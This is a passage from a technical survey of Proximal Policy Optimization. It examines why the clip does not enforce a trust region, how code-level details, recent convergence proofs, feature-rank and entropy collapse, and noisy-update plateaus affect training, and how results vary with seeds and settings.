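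For a Gaussian motor command, how far the mean can move before the ratio reaches the limit depends on where the sampled command fell. If the command was one standard deviation above the mean, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the mean has moved 0.2 standard deviations toward it. This shift also gives a KL divergence of 0.02, twice the limit TRPO used.

### Why the clip is not a constraint

PPO's first gradient step on each batch is the unclipped step that A2C takes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the length of this step therefore depends on the steepness of the objective, not on the clip. With a high learning rate, the step can move a ratio well past 1.2. Clipping takes effect only after a ratio has left the interval, and then it just removes that sample's gradient, so nothing pulls the ratio back.

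Even after an action's probability ratio passes the clip limit, samples of other actions can push it further. Suppose the old policy chooses action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and their advantages are 1 and −9. Samples of B stop contributing once B's probability has fallen to 0.08. Samples of A keep contributing because A's ratio cannot exceed 1.11, which is below the upper limit of 1.2. Raising A's probability lowers B's further. The clipped objective is highest for a policy that never chooses B, whose KL divergence from the old policy is infinite. PPO avoids reaching that policy in one update only because it takes a limited number of small steps.

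Momentum has a similar effect. Optimizers such as Adam, which PPO usually uses, move the weights along a running average of recent gradients. If that average keeps 90 percent of its value at each step and a steady gradient vanishes, the weights still move in the old direction by a total distance of about nine earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping interval whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the same direction as the gradient that clipping removed for that sample. In a count over a million samples, this condition held in 25 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the task. They also measured the ratios at the end of each update, using a clip range of 0.2 and ten seeds per task. More than 30 percent of the ratios were outside the interval on Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm.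 The largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost every task.

Keeping a sampled action's ratio inside the interval would still not limit the KL divergence in that state. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first action's probability unchanged and move all of the third's to the second. The sampled action's ratio would stay at 1, but the KL divergence would become infinite.

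*Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an extreme case because it concerns a single sample. Averaged over all the actions the old policy might take, $|\rho - 1|$ equals twice the total variation between the policies. If every ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, the average total variation could be at most 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit would be about twenty times too loose for TRPO's theorem to guarantee improvement, and ten times too loose for the tighter version of the bound.

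Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO's clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, and that a policy can step arbitrarily far beyond the clip boundary without returning.

### The clip or the code

Clipping can still be useful even though it doesn't fully limit updates. When Wang and colleagues widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios and KL divergences became much larger, and training fluctuated wildly and failed on all their tasks.

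Engstrom and colleagues were less favorable, finding nine features in OpenAI's PPO code that the 2017 paper left out or barely mentioned. The code rescales and clips the rewards, normalizes and clips the observations, and limits how far the critic's estimates can move. It also starts the networks from specially scaled weights, uses a particular activation function, sometimes lowers the learning rate over time and caps the length of the gradient. TRPO's code had none of these features, so earlier comparisons had confused their effect with that of the clip.

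To separate them, the researchers trained at least 80 policies for each entry in the following table:

| Version | Limit on updates | Code-level changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | clip | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Minimal PPO | clip | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | none | yes, tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL limit | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
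| TRPO with the changes | KL limit | yes, tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The code-level changes raised the scores of both PPO and TRPO on every task. With these changes, PPO scored clearly higher than TRPO on Walker2d, the two scored nearly the same on Hopper, and TRPO scored 224 higher on Humanoid. PPO's reputation for outperforming TRPO is therefore due more to the code-level changes than to clipping.

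On Humanoid and Hopper, the 95 percent confidence intervals for PPO without clipping overlap with those for standard PPO. On Walker2d, PPO without clipping scored 13 percent lower and the intervals do not overlap. After removing the clip, Engstrom and colleagues retuned the algorithm and chose a policy learning rate five to seven and a half times lower than standard PPO's, depending on the task. In the 2017 ablation, by contrast, the version without a limit kept its original learning rate and collapsed on HalfCheetah. The results probably differ because a low learning rate can provide much of the same restraint as clipping. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that repeated steps on one batch need some restraint, but weak evidence that it has to be clipping.

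Engstrom and colleagues also measured the size of the updates on Humanoid. The largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit of 1.2, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Minimal PPO and standard PPO use the same clip, yet the divergence rose throughout training in minimal PPO and peaked halfway through in standard PPO, so the surrounding code evidently affected how far the policy moved. Wang and colleagues measured the largest divergence in any sampled state instead of the average, and found that it grew as training went on. Both findings can be true of the same run, because the average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a few states.

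### Repairs

Many PPO programs add a second limit. Some use KL early stopping, which measures the average KL divergence during the epochs and stops training on the batch once the divergence passes a threshold. This prevents further steps but does not undo the one that crossed the threshold. Other programs adjust the learning rate to keep the divergence near a target. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues did this as well as clipping when they trained simulated humanoids to run and steer. Xie and colleagues consider both early stopping and adaptive learning rates workarounds for a flaw in the clip, though they acknowledge that adaptive learning rates make PPO more stable.

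Wang and colleagues changed the objective instead. One variant reverses the slope outside the interval, which pulls back a ratio that has gone too far. Their main method, Truly PPO, subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, but only when the divergence in a state exceeds a threshold and the sample's term in the objective has improved. Its average reward over the last 40 percent of episodes was 4,085 on Walker2d (3,276 for PPO) and 3,264 on Hopper (2,849 for PPO). It did slightly worse than PPO on one of the six robotics tasks.

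"Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" also proves that Truly PPO never makes the policy worse, but the proof does not cover the version tested in the paper. The proof requires the penalty coefficient from TRPO's theorem, which was 39,600 in the earlier example, while the experiments used 5. It also uses the largest divergence over all states, which the practical algorithm does not compute.

Simple Policy Optimization, or SPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

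$$L^{\text{SPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2\right]$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope of the SPO objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at the start, 0 at a ratio of 1.2 and −1 at a ratio of 1.4. Every sample keeps a gradient that points toward its own limit. In the example with actions A and B, the SPO objective peaks when A's probability is about 0.92, whereas the clipped objective keeps rising until that probability reaches 1.

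Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated robotics tasks with five seeds each. They averaged the deviation $|\rho - 1|$ over each batch and reported the highest average during training. With three-layer policy networks, PPO outscored SPO on three tasks, and its deviation on those tasks peaked between 0.17 and 0.23. On two others, PPO's deviation passed 2,500 and it scored lower than SPO, by a wide margin on one. With seven layers, PPO's deviation passed 100 and its returns fell on every task. SPO's deviation stayed below 0.2, and it outscored PPO on all six.

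The true average of $|\rho - 1|$ over the old policy's actions cannot exceed 2, so a deviation in the thousands must come from a few sampled actions to which the new policy gives a far higher probability density. It does not measure the distance between the two policies. The researchers also left all other settings unchanged when they deepened the networks, and a lower learning rate might have rescued PPO, as it largely did in the tests without a clip. Still, SPO had the practical advantage of not needing retuning. Where PPO's ratios stayed under control, the stricter limit often reduced performance somewhat.

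Tan and colleagues point out that a small clip range $\epsilon$ keeps the direction of an update reliable but also keeps the update short. They let PPO finish its epochs as usual and then multiplied the change in the weights by a tuned factor. Standard PPO corresponds to a factor of 1, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that value. With 64 seeds per task, tuning the factor improved results by 5 to 10 percent on two of three groups of tasks, and not at all on the third. Their baseline, which came from a search that trained 38,400 agents, was unusually strong.

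### What the 2026 proofs establish

Several papers from 2026 prove that versions of PPO converge. In most of them, convergence means that the gradient of the return becomes small at some point in training or on average. A policy with a small gradient may be the best one, or it may be stuck at a local optimum or on a plateau. Such a result also does not rule out a collapse during training.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat the algorithm as gradient ascent with increasingly inaccurate gradients. The first step on each batch follows a correct gradient. The later ones are biased, because both the states and the advantages come from the old policy. They prove that this bias grows at most in proportion to the distance the weights have moved:

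$$\left|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})\right| \le R\,|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}|$$

Here $g$ is PPO's expected gradient and $R$ is a constant. If the learning rate is small enough, the extra epochs help more than they hurt, and they require no new data. This may explain why PPO works even with small learning rates, since taking many steps on the same batch can compensate for the small size of each step. Sampling noise and the critic's bias each keep the resulting bound from shrinking to zero.

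The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, scores that are bounded and change smoothly with the weights, and a critic whose bias has a known limit. Döring and colleagues call the proof's constants "huge" and offer the result as structural insight. They also simplify the clip by removing a sample's gradient whenever its ratio is outside the interval, regardless of the advantage's sign. Apart from discounting, this is the version without the minimum, which failed in Wang and colleagues' tests. The theorem is consistent with that failure because it requires very small steps, but the failure shows that the guarantee implies little about training at ordinary settings.

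Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyze PPO with its actual clipping and a critic that learns alongside the actor. Their theorem jointly bounds the average squared gradient and the critic's average error if the actor learns slowly enough relative to the critic. This condition is unnecessary at $\lambda = 1$, where the advantages do not depend on the critic's bootstrapped estimates.

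The guarantees from Su and colleagues rest on three demanding assumptions: every relevant action keeps a probability above some fixed minimum, the critic can represent the true values exactly, and the average KL divergence from the old policy stays within a budget $\kappa$ at every gradient step. The clip does not enforce that budget, so a program has to do so by other means, such as early stopping. Su and colleagues caution that an uncalibrated check on the batch does not prove that the budget holds over all the states the old policy would visit. They also state that the guarantees do not extend to unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

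One term in their bound goes against a common intuition about the clip range. The error due to clipping is proportional to

$$\kappa\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

For a fixed KL budget, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the squared factor in the upper bound on the error from 36 to 121. A narrower clip removes the gradients of more samples, so the update may represent the batch less faithfully. This suggests that a narrower clip is not necessarily safer, although the actual error may not follow the bound.

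*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result, convergence to the global optimum, for a narrower class of policies, which take a softmax over scores that are linear in the weights. The algorithm includes a KL penalty, which by itself keeps the probability ratios within constant limits. With a wide enough clip range, no ratio reaches the clip, so the clipped algorithm makes the same updates as the unclipped one and the guarantee comes entirely from the penalty.

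*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts PPO to model predictive control, where a controller plans a short way ahead at every step. It proves that the squared gradient at the best iteration shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. The proof assumes exact averages instead of samples, so it leaves out the sampling noise that causes much of the trouble in practice.

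### Tail-mass collapse

PPO computes advantages with GAE, which averages $n$-step estimates and is meant to multiply the weight by $\lambda$ for each extra step. Near the end of an episode, only the shortest of these estimates exist, and the standard formula gives all the weight intended for the missing ones to the longest that remains. Döring and colleagues noticed this while modeling PPO's finite rollouts and call it tail-mass collapse. With ten steps left and $\lambda = 0.95$, the longest estimate receives 63 percent of the weight.

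The proposed correction spreads the weights over the available estimates in the intended proportions, which in this case would give the longest estimate about 8 percent. In the earlier three-step example, with TD errors of −1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 0.95$, it reduces the first action's advantage from the standard 3.61 to 1.25. The correction reduces variance by relying more on the critic, but this also increases the effect of the critic's bias.

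On Lunar Lander, a game in which the last moments before touchdown matter most, the researchers changed only this part of a standard PPO program and ran 20 seeds. The corrected version learned substantially faster and landed sooner. A version that adjusted the weights only for the 1,000-step time limit, not for the actual end of each episode, performed about the same as standard PPO. A small test on Ant also went well, but the researchers have not yet established on which tasks the extra bias outweighs the benefit.

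## Why can training stall or collapse despite the limits?

PPO's clip only compares the policy before and after a single update, at the sampled states and actions. Training can still fail over thousands of updates that each seem harmless. Sometimes the network gradually loses the ability to tell states apart, and the return collapses. In other cases the network can still learn, but the return stops rising because each update moves the policy too far for the amount of data it is based on. A policy can also stop improving because it no longer tries new actions. These failures need different remedies, and the learning curve alone is often not enough to tell them apart.

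### Feature rank and dead neurons

In a typical Atari program, the policy network turns the screen into 512 numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each action. The feature rank is the smallest number of independent directions needed to reproduce 99 percent of the features' variation over a batch of states. If the rank falls to 1, the final layer can base its scores only on a state's position along a single line.

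Many of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every state in the batch. No gradient passes through a dead neuron, so training on those states does not change its incoming weights. A network with many dead neurons tends to lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning anything new. Researchers measure this by training a saved copy of the network for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialized network, then recording the remaining error.

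Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked these quantities in *No Representation, No Trust*. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds for each setting. To vary the number of gradient steps per batch, they used 4, 6 or 8 epochs on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on the robots.

The inputs to the feature layer's neurons grew larger on every task. The policy's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, which tested each of four robots with two types of neuron. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. More epochs made the rank fall sooner, but fewer epochs did not prevent a collapse. In Phoenix, PPO also collapsed with four epochs, a common default, when training was extended to 200 million steps.

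After a collapse on Atari, the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities on every screen. Its feature neurons were dead, so its output depended only on the final layer's constant terms. The network's ability to fit new targets had also deteriorated sharply, which helps explain why further training did not repair it. On Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high at that point, so the critic did not cause the collapse. On Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's.

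### How an update gets past the clip

PPO clips each sample separately, which works best when an update for one state hardly affects the others. As the feature rank falls, the features of different states come closer to lying along the same line, and so do the gradients.

Moalla and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two states, $x$ and $y$, and a single working feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in $x$ and 3 in $y$, and the old policy gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states. If $d$ is the difference between the two actions' weights in the final layer, the first action's probabilities are

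$$\pi(a_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \pi(a_1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3d}}$$

With a clip range of 0.1, each sample stops contributing when its ratio reaches 1.1. If the steps are small, training proceeds as follows:

| $d$ | Ratio in $x$ | Ratio in $y$ | Samples still contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | both |
| 0.067 | 1.03 | 1.10 | only $x$ |
| 0.201 | 1.10 | 1.29 | neither |

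The clip removes the gradient from $y$ when it should, but the sample from $x$ keeps raising $d$. As a result, the probability in $y$ changes almost three times as much as the clip range suggests. If each state had its own feature, the ratio in $y$ would have stopped at 1.10. If the feature were 1 in $x$ and −1 in $y$, each step that made the action more likely in one state would make it less likely in the other, even though the action is good in both.

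Wang and colleagues proved that a clipped ratio moves further outside the interval when the rest of the batch pushes in the same direction. The two-state example gives one reason why that happens. Measurements on Phoenix fit this explanation. When the feature rank was high, it had no clear relation to how far ratios went outside the interval, but at single-digit ranks, the ratios below the lower limit were much further from it. The link between rank and ratios therefore explains how the clip fails near a collapse better than it explains why the features deteriorate.

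### Penalizing changes in the features

The remedy that Moalla and colleagues propose is Proximal Feature Optimization, or PFO. It adds a penalty for changing the features during an update:

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_\theta(s) - z_{\text{old}}(s) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the vector of inputs to the feature neurons, before the ReLU. The penalty acts on the inputs because a dead neuron's output would pass no gradient. With PFO, the feature rank rose, fewer neurons died and the ratios strayed less. None of the 15 runs on Phoenix or the 15 on NameThisGame, another Atari game, ended in collapse.

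This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and the collapses stopped. But PFO's penalty on the features also limits how much the policy changes, so the test can't fully separate the benefit of healthier features from the benefit of smaller updates. The researchers did not tune the size of the penalty, and they tested it on the tasks with the worst collapses. Their networks were small and had no normalization layers, weight decay or memory, so PFO may be less useful for networks that have them.

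The same experiments help explain when the actor and critic should share layers. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, sharing every layer except the output layers kept the feature rank from falling extremely low and sometimes raised returns. On Gravitar, the critic's features deteriorated because rewards were rare, and sharing layers made the policy deteriorate too. When the researchers hid 90 percent of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing became harmful there as well.

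### Long runs and the Adam optimizer

Many robot benchmarks are too short to reveal a collapse. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained PPO on the four-legged Ant for 50 million steps, while such experiments typically last 3 million. Averaged over 30 runs, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's neurons had become inactive. The researchers think the policy forgot how to walk and the network had lost the plasticity to learn it again.

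Part of the damage comes from Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. By default, the first average keeps 90 percent of its value at each step ($\beta_1 = 0.9$) and the second keeps 99.9 percent ($\beta_2 = 0.999$). Suppose the gradient for a weight has been 1 for a long time and then jumps to 100. The first average rises to 10.9. The second, which responds more slowly, rises to 11, and its square root is 3.3, so the step becomes 3.3 times its normal length. With both parameters at 0.99, the same jump would shrink the step to a fifth of its normal length.

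Dohare and colleagues tested this change in a harder version of the task, in which the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps. Equal parameters made the failure less severe, but performance still declined. Adding L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, largely prevented the decline, but on its own it had to be so strong that it kept the policy from improving beyond a mediocre level. Continual backpropagation combined with a weaker L2 penalty also largely prevented the decline. Continual backpropagation regularly replaces a few of the least useful neurons with new ones, whose outgoing weights start at zero so that they do not immediately change the policy.

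Equal Adam parameters have not helped in every test. In tests by Moalla and colleagues, equal parameters improved the features on Atari but did not prevent collapse. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that they had no benefit over the default on Atari or on Craftax, a survival game. It also found that resetting Adam completely for each new batch made PPO much worse on Craftax. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several remedies from other kinds of training failed, and that some were worse than doing nothing. Only a class of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

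### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy's entropy is 0.69 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability, and 0.056 when the probabilities are 99 and 1 percent. Some decline in entropy is normal during training, but in an entropy collapse the policy settles on a few actions before it has found good ones. An action with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a batch of 100 choices, in which case the batch gives no direct evidence about whether that action is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which less exploration narrows the policy further. In one run, the entropy of a language model trained to search for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

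The collapsed Atari policies had the opposite problem, since they acted almost at random in every state. On continuous control tasks, entropy collapse and plasticity loss are harder to separate. A Gaussian policy loses entropy when its spread $\sigma$ shrinks. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that this may account for much of the failure on the Ant. They repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 seeds and recorded the spread. It shrank severely in the runs that collapsed, while L2 regularization kept it larger.

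They then trained standard PPO without L2 regularization, but forced the policy's spread to follow the values recorded with L2. The returns were comparable to those with L2, and the final policies performed equally well when tested without noise. L2 regularization therefore seems to help on this task mainly by preserving exploration. The same may not be true on Atari, where the policies have no spread parameter and the collapsed ones had high entropy.

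A small spread also requires smaller updates, because it makes the scores larger. Grieco and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that the curvature of PPO's objective also grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If the spread falls to a tenth, the largest stable learning rate falls to about a hundredth. When they let the spread shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$, PPO no longer collapsed, but its return stayed only slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. The smaller steps did not restore the exploration that the robot needed to adapt to new ground.

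In another experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints and continued training. Resetting the spread to its initial value of 1 made the arm adapt much better. On a real arm with 50 targets, the average score rose from about −0.01 to 0.045. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm, so this result gives little information about variation between training runs.

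The standard remedy for entropy collapse is a larger entropy bonus, but the right size can be hard to find. In a language model training experiment reported in *CE-GPPO* (2025), a bonus coefficient of 0.001 only slowed the collapse, and 0.003 made the entropy explode.

### Plateaus from large, noisy updates

A policy can also stop improving while its network is still able to learn. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) model each PPO iteration as one step of a noisy outer optimization loop. The step size of this loop is how far the policy moves between rollouts, and the noise is the mismatch between the objective on the batch and the true objective. The gradient steps within an iteration form a separate inner loop with its own learning rate.

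A one-dimensional problem shows what the model predicts. Suppose an algorithm minimizes $x^2$, but each measurement of the gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta(2x + \text{noise})$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, $x$ moves from 10 to near the minimum in a single step, but then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\eta = 0.05$, it needs about 42 steps to get close, but the standard deviation falls to 0.115. The larger step can achieve the same accuracy if the algorithm averages 19 measurements per step. Smaller steps or more data per step can therefore fix this kind of plateau.

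To vary the outer step size without changing the data, Beukman and colleagues used PPO-EWMA, a variant that Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced in 2022. In ordinary PPO, the clip's reference is the policy that collected the data. PPO-EWMA still uses that policy to correct for the age of the data, but takes a second policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, as the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \min\left(r\hat{A}, \; \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

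The weights of $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ are a moving average of the policy's recent weights, and the average keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its value at each gradient step. The weights in the average have a mean age of $1/(1-\beta) - 1$ steps. At $\beta = 1024/1025$ this is 1,024 steps, the same as in ordinary PPO with 2,048 gradient steps per batch. An older reference restrains the policy more, because the policy has to stay close to an earlier version of itself.

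Beukman and colleagues trained one policy to move 512 different simulated two-dimensional robots, with five seeds for each setting. When the reference was too recent, the success rate leveled off early, although the updates and gradients remained large. Tuning the learning rate did not make up for a reference only eight steps old.

The researchers then loaded policies from the plateau and continued training with an older reference. Learning resumed immediately, and performance reached the same level as in runs that had used the older reference from the start. Switching to a more recent reference lowered performance to the corresponding plateau. This is strong evidence that the updates caused the plateau, since a permanently damaged network would not have recovered so quickly.

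A wide clip range or too many epochs also caused early plateaus, though looser limits on updates worked with larger batches. The researchers combine batch size and update size in the data-to-divergence ratio, which is the number of time steps in a batch divided by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For example, 2,048 simulators running for 256 steps each produce 524,288 time steps. The ratio is then about 52 million if the KL divergence is 0.01, and about 5.2 million if it is 0.1. Training plateaued early when the ratio was low and progressed slowly when it was high. The best ratio rose with the length of training, so updates that suit a short run may be too large or too noisy for a long one.

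### A million simulators

Adding simulators raises the data-to-divergence ratio because each batch contains more data and the reference policy is older when measured in time steps. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size unchanged and taking more gradient steps. On a set of difficult robotics tasks with 24,576 simulators, reducing the minibatch from 98,304 samples to the usual 16,384 was enough to improve PPO substantially.

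Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the standard 2,048 simulators, PPO stopped improving before ten billion steps and later got worse. With 1,048,576 simulators on 128 graphics processors, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher success rate. To save time, the researchers departed from their own recommendation and used minibatches 16 times larger with a learning rate four times higher.

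This run changed several things at once, but smaller tests with 8,192 simulators help explain the result. In these tests, an older reference delayed the plateau, while searching through more candidate puzzles did not help by itself. A learning rate five times lower also avoided the early plateau but made training impractically slow. So the learning rate can affect this kind of plateau, even though it could not compensate for a very recent reference in the earlier experiment.

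Beukman and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with frequent rewards, where small changes to a policy usually cause small changes in return. If rewards are rare, a larger batch may still contain no successful attempt. The method is also too expensive for many teams. A program can imitate a million simulators by collecting data from fewer for longer, but this may be too slow. Kinetix was also a favorable test for the method, because earlier results there were far from the best possible score.

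### Telling the failures apart

The same learning curve can have different causes, since the Kinetix plateau eventually turned into a decline and an entropy collapse can look like convergence. Measurements of the policy and its network are more informative:

| Failure | Signs during the run | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating features | growing inputs to the feature neurons, falling rank, dead neurons, nearly identical action probabilities in all states | PFO or replacing unused neurons, before the collapse |
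| Updates too large for their noise | flat return despite large policy changes and gradients | stronger restraint or more data per update |
| Entropy collapse | entropy or spread falls while the return stays flat | more exploration, or an earlier snapshot with a larger entropy bonus |

No single measurement is enough to diagnose a stall or collapse. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the KL divergence per update rose as PPO deteriorated in long robot runs. Such a rise is a useful warning, but updates can also be large when training plateaus with a healthy network. Entropy can fall because the policy has learned the task, so *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses an entropy collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward stays flat.

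Counting dead neurons can also miss plasticity loss. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), resetting inactive neurons kept their number near zero, but on some tasks the network still lost rank, a measure of how many independent ways it can change its outputs. After a complete collapse, the probability ratios return to the clip interval because the policy hardly changes anymore, so ratios measured only from that point on will look normal.

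The most direct way to test whether oversized updates caused the problem is to continue training from a saved policy with tighter limits, as in the checkpoint experiment. If learning resumes, they probably did. If it does not, the network may have lost plasticity, or the policy may have stopped exploring. Tighter limits do not reliably prevent loss of plasticity. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) found that PPO collapsed on a changing series of Procgen video games regardless of the strength of its KL penalty. Moalla and colleagues found that narrowing the clip range did not consistently delay the collapse.

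The accounts of collapse and of plateaus are compatible because they describe networks in different conditions. The plateaued network could still learn and recovered when the updates became smaller or less noisy, while the collapsed one could no longer fit new targets. In both accounts, too many epochs on one batch can be harmful. Large, noisy updates may cause a plateau first and degrade the network's features later, but the experiments so far do not establish how often one failure leads to the other.

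## How much does a result depend on the seed, the settings and the code?

A PPO run that collapses with one random seed may succeed with another, and small changes in the settings or the code can have just as large an effect. This makes it hard to tell which of two algorithms is better. It also makes it harder to choose a policy for a real machine, because an engineer usually picks one from a handful of runs.

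### Same settings, different seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

That p-value calls for caution because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will look extreme by chance. If ten results follow a bell curve, comparing the best five with the worst five typically gives a p-value of about 0.003. The experiment therefore shows that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, but not how often. This was a serious problem at the time because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson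 and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Results from only a few seeds can still mislead. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a method that learns from comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. With three seeds, it seemed to be the method least sensitive to its settings, but a preregistered ten-seed test did not confirm this. Across nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, PPO's worst combination on Lunar Lander kept 54 percent of the improvement its best achieved, compared with 89 percent for the new method. On Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-link pendulum, PPO kept 92 percent and the new method kept 74 percent.

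### The settings that matter most

A larger network can be enough to make PPO fail. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 neurons to layers of 400 and 300, PPO's return fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah. The KL divergence of the updates was on average 34 times higher with the larger network. The researchers suggest that a lower learning rate or a different clip range might have compensated.

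The largest study of such choices is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* by Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020). They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 policies on five simulated robots. Varying everything at random produced very poor policies, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, along with the learning rate, while keeping the other choices close to the standard PPO settings. They trained each configuration with three seeds and used the median score.

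These choices had some of the largest effects:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | Smaller starting weights in the last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent |
| Normalizing observations | Crucial on every robot except Hopper |
| Normalizing the critic's targets | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
| Discount factor | Strong effect, with 0.99 reasonable on all five robots |
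| Learning rate | Strong effect, with 0.0003 good on all five |
| Time steps per batch | Strong effect, worth tuning for each task |

Small final-layer weights center the first actions on zero, whatever the robot observes, but papers rarely mentioned this choice. PPO's clipped objective beat the alternatives on four robots and came close to the best on HalfCheetah. Extra KL penalties and entropy bonuses helped only on HalfCheetah, perhaps because clipping and the carefully initialized policy already had the same effects.

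These results describe PPO after some tuning. Andrychowicz and colleagues mostly compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 20 random configurations. Taking the median of three seeds also hides a single failed run, so the study is better evidence of how fast PPO usually learns than of its risk of collapse.

Results conflict on which activation function works best. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best returns with ReLU or a close variant, while Andrychowicz and colleagues later found ReLU the worst option and tanh, a smooth alternative, the best. The best choice probably depends on the other settings.

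The choice of optimizer can also affect how consistent the results are. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) trained PPO on 160 artificial control problems whose best possible result is known, using Adam on half of them and RAdam, a variant of Adam, on the other half. The variance in how far the policies fell short of the optimum was 2.6 times as large with one optimizer as with the other.

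PPO is more fragile on some tasks than on others. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) tested clip ranges from 0.01 to 100 and found none that clearly beat the usual 0.2.

### Details in the code

Two programs can share every published setting and still differ. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the details a programmer has to match to reproduce OpenAI's official PPO code.

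The Adam optimizer adds a tiny constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. OpenAI's PPO sets this constant to 0.00001, while PyTorch, a common programming library, uses 0.00000001 by default. The 2017 PPO paper does not mention it. For a weight with a steady gradient of one millionth, the PyTorch default allows 99 percent of a full step, while OpenAI's value allows only 9 percent. The blog post includes the constant for exact reproduction and gives no evidence that it raises returns.

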